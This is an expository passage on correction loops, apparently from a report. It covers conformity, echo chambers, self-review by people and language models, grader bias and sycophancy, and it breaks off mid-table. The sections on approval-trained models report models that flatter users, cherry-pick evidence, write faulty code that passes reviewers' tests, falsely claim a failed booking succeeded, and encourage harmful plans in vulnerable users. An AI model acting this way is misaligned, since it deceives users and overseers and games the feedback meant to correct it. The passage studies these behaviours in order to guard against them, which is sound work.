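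Rewards may also affect how much people conform. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 141 people in 23 groups were asked to locate places on a map of London. When rewards depended on individual accuracy, people who saw the group's average position moved their estimates towards it, and the group's error rose. When rewards depended on the group's accuracy, seeing the average affected neither the diversity of the group's estimates nor its error. Copying a good average is sensible for someone who wants to be right, but it removes information the group could have used.

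### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

All of these experiments gave people estimates from others they had no particular reason to distrust. People in real groups also choose whom to listen to and whom to believe. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2020) distinguishes two problems that can result from these choices.

An *epistemic bubble* is a group or network that has left out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They might be intelligent and reliable, and keep him well informed about opera, but he could miss the news that his country was sliding into fascism.

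An *echo chamber* is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders because the community has discredited the outsiders. Members must share some core beliefs, which include reasons for the distrust. Nguyen draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of American conservative media, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem untrustworthy. This gave his listeners a reason to dismiss outside views even when they heard them.

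Adding outside sources can therefore fix a bubble, but it can fail to fix an echo chamber or even make the echo chamber worse. Suppose a member of the tax team is 80% sure that the assistant's advice on home offices is correct, and several outside advisers independently object to it. The table shows how sure the member should be after each objection, given three beliefs about the advisers.

| Objections heard | Advisers are right 80% of the time | Advisers object equally often whether the advice is right or wrong | Advisers object to 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice |
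|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 6% | 80% | 93% |

A member in a bubble might hold the belief in the first column of percentages, and would change their mind after hearing from two advisers. The last column could describe someone whose colleagues have said that outside advisers fear losing business and attack the assistant hardest when it is right. This person would take every objection as confirmation of what their colleagues said. The updating is valid in all three cases. The fault is in the belief about the advisers, so telling the member to reason more carefully wouldn't help.

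Choosing people for their views can also create false agreement in a group, even if no one copies or discredits anyone. In another of Nguyen's examples, a person who believes in the Paleo diet trusts certain peers because they believe in it too. Even if the peers reached that view independently, their agreement is weak evidence because it was the reason for choosing them. The tax team would make the same mistake if it tried ten model graders, kept the three that agreed most often with the senior accountant, and then counted their agreement with her as confirmation.

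Agreement that is not independent can still be evidence. Nguyen accepts an argument by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey that people may have good reasons for choosing whom to follow. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but they know how to recognise competent specialists, so their agreement is some evidence that the specialists deserve trust.

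### How common echo chambers are

Researchers disagree about how often people end up in echo chambers, partly because they measure different things. *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that every study with clear evidence of echo chambers used digital trace data, such as records of what people shared or whom they followed. The studies that found no evidence relied on people's own reports. Trace data record behaviour accurately but often cover only one platform, so they may miss other sources, such as television news. Surveys can cover all of a person's sources, but people may misremember what they read.

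The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment* (2023) concludes that very few people are in echo chambers or filter bubbles. It defines both by exposure, as situations where people mainly receive information and connect with others that confirm what they already believe. This is closer to what Nguyen calls a bubble. Evidence that most people meet opposing views is good evidence against widespread bubbles, but it doesn't show whether people believe those views. A study of Nguyen's echo chambers would also have to measure trust. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* warns that public debate often uses these terms differently from the scientific work.

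Carey and Ventham (2025) argue in *There is no fresh air* that echo chambers are everywhere and often harmless. They say that existing definitions, including Nguyen's, fit almost every group that shares a belief. People have limited time and make mistakes, so they need groups that filter information and tell them whom to ignore. An accountant who dismisses anonymous tax tips on a web forum is trusting insiders over outsiders, and is probably right to do so.

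This objection shows that distrust of outsiders isn't a fault in itself, but a correction loop needs some way to discover when the distrust is mistaken. If the accountants ignore the forum because a sample of its tips proved wrong, a later sample could change their minds, but nothing on the forum can correct them if they treat every tip as further proof that it is worthless. The tax team could give insiders and outsiders the same known-answer test and have it marked by someone who doesn't know who gave each answer. The results would add evidence about whom to trust, whereas more objections from the same outsiders would not. The test would work only if the members accepted the answer key, so the team should agree on the key before anyone sees the results.

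### Collecting judgments before discussion

A group can use discussion without losing the information its members started with. The tax team could follow four steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

**Collecting judgments in writing before discussion.** Each accountant records a verdict, a confidence level and the main reason before seeing anyone else's, and each model grader runs without access to the other graders' scores. The cascade model supports this most clearly, since eleven separate verdicts are right 88% of the time and a line of copied ones 71%. The experiments by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues support it less directly, because every group in both gave private estimates first and neither tested skipping that step. Writing judgments first can't remove errors that come from shared evidence or training.

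**First estimates are worth keeping.** Discussion can make estimates better or worse, and a team that overwrites the first ones can't tell which happened. The method that Almaatouq and colleagues used to predict whether unequal influence would help needs the first estimates but not the right answers. They suggest that past questions of the same kind might serve as a guide, and cite research in which similar tasks tended to produce similar distributions. A record of who changed their mind may also be useful. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using how strongly each person resists influence, which fits the finding by Becker and colleagues that more accurate people revised less. But stubborn people can be wrong, so the team should use questions with known answers to test whether resistance predicts accuracy before giving anyone extra weight.

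A facilitator can circulate what each reviewer found, such as "the guide cites a rule that has lapsed", before revealing the verdicts. In theory this works because reviewers don't have to guess at the evidence behind a verdict. Bang and Frith report that unhurried discussion in small groups has been very successful, because arguing for and against an opinion lets people judge the evidence behind it. Delaware Public Media describes two studies by Navajas and colleagues in which small-group discussion reduced error on trivia or general knowledge questions. The groups most often said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together, rather than following the most confident member. These findings support sharing reasons, but they don't show that reasons must come before verdicts. Reasons can also be less credible than actions, since a reviewer can invent a reason after choosing a verdict.

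**The team can watch for falling spread without rising accuracy.** This step has the most direct experimental support, because spread fell sharply in the experiments by Lorenz, Becker, Jayles and their colleagues, whether or not accuracy improved much. For yes-or-no verdicts, the team can count unanimous decisions instead of measuring spread. Suppose five reviewers judge 40 known-answer items before and after discussion.

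| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict correct | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Unanimous verdicts | 20 | 36 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 1 | 6 |

After discussion, the majority is right as often as before, but a unanimous verdict is wrong 17% of the time instead of 5%. If the team releases unanimous answers without further checks, discussion raises the number of unchecked wrong verdicts from one to six. The team could still use discussion to bring out reasons, and use the first-round verdicts to decide which answers need another check.

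## When people and models review their own work

In *self-review*, the only feedback is the producer's own second look at the work, so the loop gains no new evidence. Self-review can still catch slips, since a careless mistake may not happen twice. It is less likely to catch a misconception, because the producer still holds it while reviewing.

Suppose 40 of every 100 wrong tax answers are slips and 60 come from rules the assistant learned incorrectly. If a second look corrects half of the slips and none of the other errors, it fixes 20% of the wrong answers. For an assistant that starts at 90% accuracy, those fixes add 2 percentage points, so overall accuracy improves only if the second look makes fewer than about 2.2% of the right answers wrong.

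### People judging their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people judge an argument more carefully when they think someone else wrote it. In their second experiment, 174 people gave quick, intuitive answers to five logic problems. They then saw each problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. Reviewing their own answers didn't improve their average score, which was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after. On the problem used in the next stage of the experiment, people changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

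Next, the participants saw all five problems, each with an answer and argument attributed to "another participant". For one problem, the answer and argument were actually their own, and the researchers showed them a false record of their original answer. People who had been wrong saw the right answer recorded as theirs, and people who had been right saw a common wrong one. Afterwards, 46% said they had noticed a switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

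The other participants rejected 34 of their own 49 arguments for wrong answers (69%) and 16 of their 37 for right answers (43%). This raised the share of right answers from 43% to 64%. During self-review, the same people had changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones. An earlier experiment with 237 people gave similar rejection rates, 66% for wrong answers and 41% for right ones.

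The high rejection rates partly reflect the design. People who rejected the argument kept the answer they believed was theirs, and for those who had been wrong, the false record supplied the right answer, which an ordinary second look wouldn't do. The gap between the rejection rates for wrong answers (69%) and right answers (43%) is better evidence of careful judgment, because loyalty to the recorded answer would have raised both rates. Even so, at these rates, a group that started above 62% accuracy would have ended up less accurate.

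Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers the sceptical reading that some participants weren't paying attention. People who had answered correctly were twice as likely to notice the switch (61% against 30%), so the main result describes the weaker reasoners. Inattention would explain why they missed the switch, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. The people who noticed the switch showed the same tendency on the problems without one. An accountant could try something similar by reviewing her old answers unsigned and mixed with her colleagues', although this wouldn't correct a rule she had learned wrongly.

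### Early failures in language models

Several papers had reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that signal on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

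| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With a right-or-wrong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The model revised an answer only when the signal marked it wrong, so it could not spoil a right one. On multiple-choice questions, the signal also ruled out an option each time. Each common-sense question has five options, so guessing among the untried ones would correct half of the errors in two attempts, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

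Huang and colleagues found two other reasons why self-review had looked better than it was. One paper's review prompt contained instructions that its first prompt had left out. When Huang's team included those instructions in the first prompt of a writing task, the score started at 81.8 and fell to 75.1 after self-review. Some comparisons also ignored how many responses each method used. Copies of a model debating arithmetic problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. A team with money for extra model calls should therefore compare self-review with fresh attempts.

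Knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee that a model can explain its mistake. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models their own faulty reasoning along with the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that didn't reveal that answer. The models then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so no right answer could become wrong. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or irrelevant. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may write better hints.

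As of 2024, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself worked on general tasks. The survey found successes on a few tasks that suited the method, such as questions whose answers divide into parts that a model can check separately. It also warns against giving a model a search engine only for the review, because comparing the reviewed answer with the first one then exaggerates the benefit of reviewing if the search engine could have improved the first answer.

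### Large gains on logic problems

Newer results are more favourable, at least for some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction without outside feedback in five models on six benchmarks. The largest gains came on satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

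Gains were smaller on 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues report each type of change as a share of all questions. Dividing each share by the proportion of answers that were initially wrong (for corrections) or right (for new errors) gives the rates used in the break-even condition.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers spoiled |
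|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

The Gemini Pro row combines two versions of the model, and its 100% refers to only seven SAT problems.

All five models improved on HLE, despite changing many right answers to wrong ones. Haiku 4.5 began with 22 right answers out of 200. It changed 17 of them to wrong answers and corrected 22 wrong answers, ending with 27 right, so its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. Because it started with so few right answers, it needed to fix only 9.6% of its errors to offset the losses, and it fixed 12.4%. A model that started above 14% would lose accuracy at the same rates. The difference between 22 corrections and 17 losses could also be due to chance.

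Haiku's second answers on HLE were close to fresh guesses. They were right 23% of the time when the first answer had been right, and 12% when it had been wrong. On SAT, Haiku kept every first answer that was right.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, three models' scores rose and two fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Such a high revision rate suggests that the model was replacing its clues whether or not they were good.

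In Zhang's tests of older models with downloadable weights, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on arithmetic. All five versions of the revision instruction that Zhang tried lowered the average accuracy of 11 models on the reading questions, and pushing a model harder to change its answer did more harm than good.

A team could revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. On the reading questions, one model scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% when a classifier decided whether to revise. But on causal reasoning, another model's classifier blocked revision that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory.

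### When checking is easier than producing

SAT suits self-review because checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. A formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments, but checking one assignment against 80 clauses of three terms each takes at most 240 look-ups. A failed clause also shows which variables to reconsider.

The same gap exists in some tax questions. Suppose income up to £10,000 is tax-free and the rest is taxed at 20%, and a client asks what salary would leave £30,000 after tax. The assistant has to work backwards. If it adds 20% of the £20,000 above the threshold to the £30,000, it will answer £34,000. It can check this answer by calculating the tax forwards. A salary of £34,000 incurs £4,800 in tax and leaves £29,200, so the answer is wrong. The correct salary is £35,000.

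The forward calculation is useful because it doesn't repeat the step that went wrong. But if the assistant wrongly believes the threshold is £12,000, it will answer £34,500, and its forward calculation will leave exactly £30,000 because it uses the same false threshold. An easier check can catch errors of method but miss errors in the facts that both calculations share.

Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two models rated each task on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it required. Self-review helped more on tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those that required more reasoning (0.54). It raised accuracy by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

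There were clear exceptions. The bracket-matching task was rated easiest to check but gained only 3.1 points. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, though they were rated below average for ease of checking. The two models' ratings agreed closely, but both sets may be wrong in the same way. The prompts may also explain some of the SAT gains, because the review prompt told models to check every clause in turn, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all.

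It may also be easy to check one answer to a question but hard to check the opposite answer. Every SAT formula in the study had a solution. Showing that a formula has none can take far more work than checking a proposed solution. Similarly, an accountant can check each deduction on a return against the rules, but it is harder to be sure that the client hasn't missed one.

### The same error in a model's own words

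Models sometimes fail to correct their own errors even when they know enough to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Tsui measured the *blind spot*, the proportion by which the model's success rate is lower when the error is in its own answer. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 21% of the time when it is in the model's own answer, the blind spot is 1 − 21/60 = 65%.

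The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that hadn't been trained to reason at length before answering. It was small or negative in reasoning models, which have had that training. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since ordinary examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and fixing it. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

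The word "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so a second look can help just by making a model use what it already knows. But every item in the benchmark contained an error, so these figures only measure how well models fix errors. A team that added "Wait" to all its answers would also have to count the correct answers that the model made wrong.

The blind spot is also weak evidence of how many of its natural errors a model could fix. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. One likely reason is that inserted errors are often slips the model knows how to fix, while many natural errors come from things it doesn't know.

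In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models differ widely in how well they recover from errors. They inserted an error near the start of a solution and let the model continue as though it had written the whole text. On school arithmetic, the reasoning model R1 reached the right answer 89.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% without an inserted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the two smallest models fell to about 10%.

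For most of the seven models, it made little difference whether they or another model had begun the solution. QwQ, a reasoning model, was an exception. It recovered in 66.4% of cases when it had begun the solution itself but only 24.0% when another model had, perhaps because an unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-checks.

### Graders that favour their own output

A model may grade an answer too generously because of where the answer appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches, or proposed code changes, and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The models rated each patch either in the conversation where they had written it or in a new conversation where the user presented it. Software tests showed which patches worked.

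When the model rated patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 0.99 chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The bias was greater for faulty patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

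Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself. The bias depended mainly on whether the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the patch. In a related test with unsafe code, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

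A known-answer test can miss this bias if its planted errors come from people or other models. The tax team's grader A runs on the same model as the assistant, so the team should include the assistant's real mistakes in the test and present them exactly as the live loop does. The team should also start a new conversation for each review, which takes almost no effort but removes only the effect of the conversation. Grader A will still apply any false rules it shares with the assistant.

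A grader that prefers its own model's answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers, one from its own model and one from a rival, and exactly one answer in each pair is right. The grader chooses its own model's answer 78 times. An accountant then finds that its model was right in 70 of the pairs.

| | Pairs | Grader A chooses the assistant | Grader A chooses the rival | Error rate |
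|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 70 | 66 | 4 | 6% |
| Rival is right | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |

Most of the preference is deserved, but grader A wrongly favours the assistant in 40% of the pairs where it could, and wrongly favours the rival in only 6%. The cause may be favouritism, or grader A may share the assistant's misconceptions. To find out, the team can change only how it presents the answers, as Khullar and colleagues did. If the 40% falls when grader A judges the same answers in a new conversation, the presentation was part of the problem. If it doesn't, the team needs a grader with different knowledge.

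A grader's undeserved preference is easier to recognise when people have already judged the work against a clear standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If a grader preferred one of those models' answers to human work that met the standard, it would be choosing the worse work, perhaps because it favoured a familiar style or failed to see what made the human work better.

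### Test runs and proof checkers

An *outside check* gives the loop information that didn't come from the producer's own judgment. For example, the result of running a program depends on what the code does, not on what its author believes it does. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that correction works well with reliable outside feedback, such as that from code interpreters and proof assistants.

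Much of the benefit comes from leaving right answers alone. Suppose self-review fixes 20% of the tax assistant's errors and spoils 3% of its right answers. If the assistant starts at 90% accuracy, it will fall to 89.3%. If a test run leads to the same fixes but never flags a right answer, accuracy will rise to 92%.

Self-review did best on SAT problems, which are also among the easiest to check externally. Mistral Large still got 35% of them wrong after reviewing its answers. A short program could test every clause and find all of those errors without flagging any correct answers. When the checking rule is that precise, a team has little reason to rely on a model's judgment.

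Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and they can contain the same mistakes as the work they check. If the assistant writes a tax calculator with last year's threshold and then writes the tests, the calculator may pass them all. The computer runs the tests independently, but the expected results are based on the same outdated threshold. An accountant could instead supply expected results based on current law.

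A *proof checker* is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps and accepted rules. It goes further than a test run because a proof can cover every possible input. Fluent writing and a confident tone don't affect its result. If the checker works correctly, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement as written.

A proof checker can't establish that the statement it checks is the one people meant. Suppose a team wants to prove that its tax calculator never charges a client more than the client earned. The team writes this as "income minus tax is at least zero" and defines both amounts as natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). In the proof checker Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is therefore true of every calculator, including one that charges 120% tax.

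The proof would be valid, so checking it again wouldn't expose the problem. Someone who understands the tax question has to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning. The team can also try to prove the statement for a calculator they know is wrong. If the checker accepts that proof too, the statement is too weak.

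## When the one being corrected shapes the feedback

A known-answer test measures a source at one moment. A source that passes may still become unreliable in use, because the producer's behaviour can change what the source sees, what it reports or which errors reach it. This can happen even if the source has no preference for its own output and no money at stake.

### Evidence shaped by a belief

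Hughes's *Epistemic Feedback Loops* describes people whose attitude towards a claim leads them to produce or select evidence for it without noticing. Camille, a domineering chief executive, wishes her company were financially stable. She unconsciously pressures the finance chief to say that it is, and then believes the answer. Levi fears that his football teammates dislike him, so he seeks out compliments and avoids anyone who might criticise him. Both end up with beliefs that fit their evidence, but Hughes argues that the beliefs are irrational because of how they got the evidence.

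He separates acquiring evidence from responding to it. Annie believes she is looking at an ordinary Paris apartment building, but it is a façade hiding a ventilation shaft. Her belief is false, but looking at buildings misleads people only in abnormal circumstances. Camille's method would mislead her even in normal circumstances, because a frightened finance chief may call a failing company stable without anything unusual happening. So Annie's belief is rational and Camille's is not, even if the company happens to be stable.

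Suppose the finance chief, without pressure, would call a stable company stable 95% of the time and a failing one stable 10% of the time. Under pressure, the figures are 99% and 90%. If Camille starts out undecided and the chief reports that the company is stable, she should be 90% sure of it if the chief wasn't pressured, but only 52% sure if the chief was. She doesn't know about the pressure, so she ends up 90% sure.

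Some epistemologists would object that rationality concerns only how people respond to the evidence they have, and that rules about gathering it are practical. On that view, Camille is a poor investigator with a rational belief. Hughes partly agrees, because Camille would make a different mistake if she ignored what the finance chief told her. His account therefore implies that once she has the evidence, no attitude she could take is fully rational, which he admits some readers will dislike. He also leaves "normal circumstances" undefined and relies on intuitions about cases. The dispute makes little difference to someone running a correction loop, because on either view Camille needs a report from someone she can't frighten.

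### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

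OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if reward signals score them highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

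Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have tested the new reward signal independently, because such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to earn those ratings would do well whether or not its answers had improved. In OpenAI's account, only the expert testers noticed the problem, and their evidence looked the weakest because it included no numbers.

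OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. The account doesn't measure how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the flattery.

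### Experiments with approval as the target

Controlled studies can separate approval from accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a *reward model* to imitate people's judgments and then trains the language model to get high scores from it. People checked the model's answers from before and after this training, with three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten for each program. The last column covers problems that the model got wrong both times.

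| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Human judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but they learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the reviewers' own tests. Errors became harder to spot, even though the reviewers were no less careful. A false pass rate measured before such training will therefore understate the rate afterwards. The models were small, and reviewers with more time would presumably have caught more errors.

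*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage the harmful plans of users who were easy to manipulate, even when they made up only 2% of all users, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration. Another language model played the users, and its instructions made the vulnerable ones reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation but not how often it does.

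### How much people reward agreement

Real people do seem to reward some flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a total of 1,604 people in two experiments on personal conflicts. Participants rated responses that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality than responses that didn't, and they trusted the model more. Those responses also made participants more convinced that the user was right and less willing to repair the relationship.

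In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a limit to this preference. In their experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot instructed to be especially sycophantic scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness, on a five-point scale, than an ordinary one. This is compatible with the finding of Cheng and colleagues because the ordinary chatbot already favoured the user's view, while their comparison model did not. People may like some validation without always wanting more.

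The preference for agreeable responses also depends on who gives the ratings and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between model responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers views from five countries. For false or refuted claims about moral and personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people chose the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points.

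Training can turn a modest preference into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where *r* is its reward and *β* is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting the user. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β = 1 and 65% of the time if β = 2. If correcting the user earns the extra unit instead, agreement falls to 8% at β = 1.

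Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring response from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

Sycophancy also has causes other than approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

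Part of the disagreement may come from treating sycophancy as one behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models. Even models with no training as assistants shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. But when the user objected to an answer they had already given, these models mostly kept it, while every version with later training was more likely to drop it. The models in both studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and neither study tested repeated training on live users' ratings. The findings still give the tax team reason to expect some sycophancy even if it never trains on thumbs-up ratings.

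### Sycophancy in recent models

The latest measurements don't show a steady decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose in generation 2.5 and returned to its earlier level in generation 3.0. Models differ widely, though. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), 17 models reversed their stance at rates from 5.3% to 55.7%, and more capable models tended to have lower rates.

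Models give in much more often in longer arguments. In Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), *SPINE*, another language model played a user who never gave up a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The table shows how often each tested model ended up asserting the false belief.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
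| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

These figures include the 2–8% of questions on which a model didn't give the correct position in its first reply. Few users would argue for 25 turns, but an automated loop easily could. If the tax assistant can reply to a grader's objection and ask for another verdict, the grader may eventually approve a wrong answer without seeing any new evidence. Starting a new conversation for each review prevents this and also reduces a grader's bias towards its own work.

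Sycophantic advice can still be useful to someone who expects it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who initially leaned in opposite directions made decisions about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and 0.81 apart after talking to the ordinary one. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The researchers suggest that users learned from the information in the advice and allowed for its usual slant. Camille couldn't allow for the slant in her finance chief's report because she didn't know about it.

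### Selecting on an imperfect score

Selection can favor work that a feedback source overrates, even if the producer never learns anything about the source. Suppose the assistant drafts several answers and the team keeps the one with the highest grade. That answer is probably better than average, but the grader probably overrated it too.

Let each score *S* be the sum of true quality *Q* and an error *E*, where *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed and the error averages zero. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is

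mean quality + (S − mean score) × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

The fraction of any apparent gain that is real is the slope of the best line for predicting quality from the score, cov(Q, S) / var(S). Because the error is independent of quality, cov(Q, S) equals var(Q). If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half.

Suppose quality and error each have a variance of 50, so that scores have a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of ten drafts will score about 15.4 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 7.7 points above average. For the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts, those figures rise to 25.1 and 12.5. More drafts still help, but the gap between score and true quality grows from 7.7 to 12.5 points.

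A grader that adds 6 points to every answer's score does no harm here, because the same answer still wins. Bias matters when it favours some answers over others, such as confident or flattering ones. Adding graders with the same bias won't remove it. Averaging the graders' scores divides the error variance only by their effective number of sources. This table gives the share of the apparent gain that is real when each grader has an error variance of 50 and their errors have correlation *r*.

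| Number of graders | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
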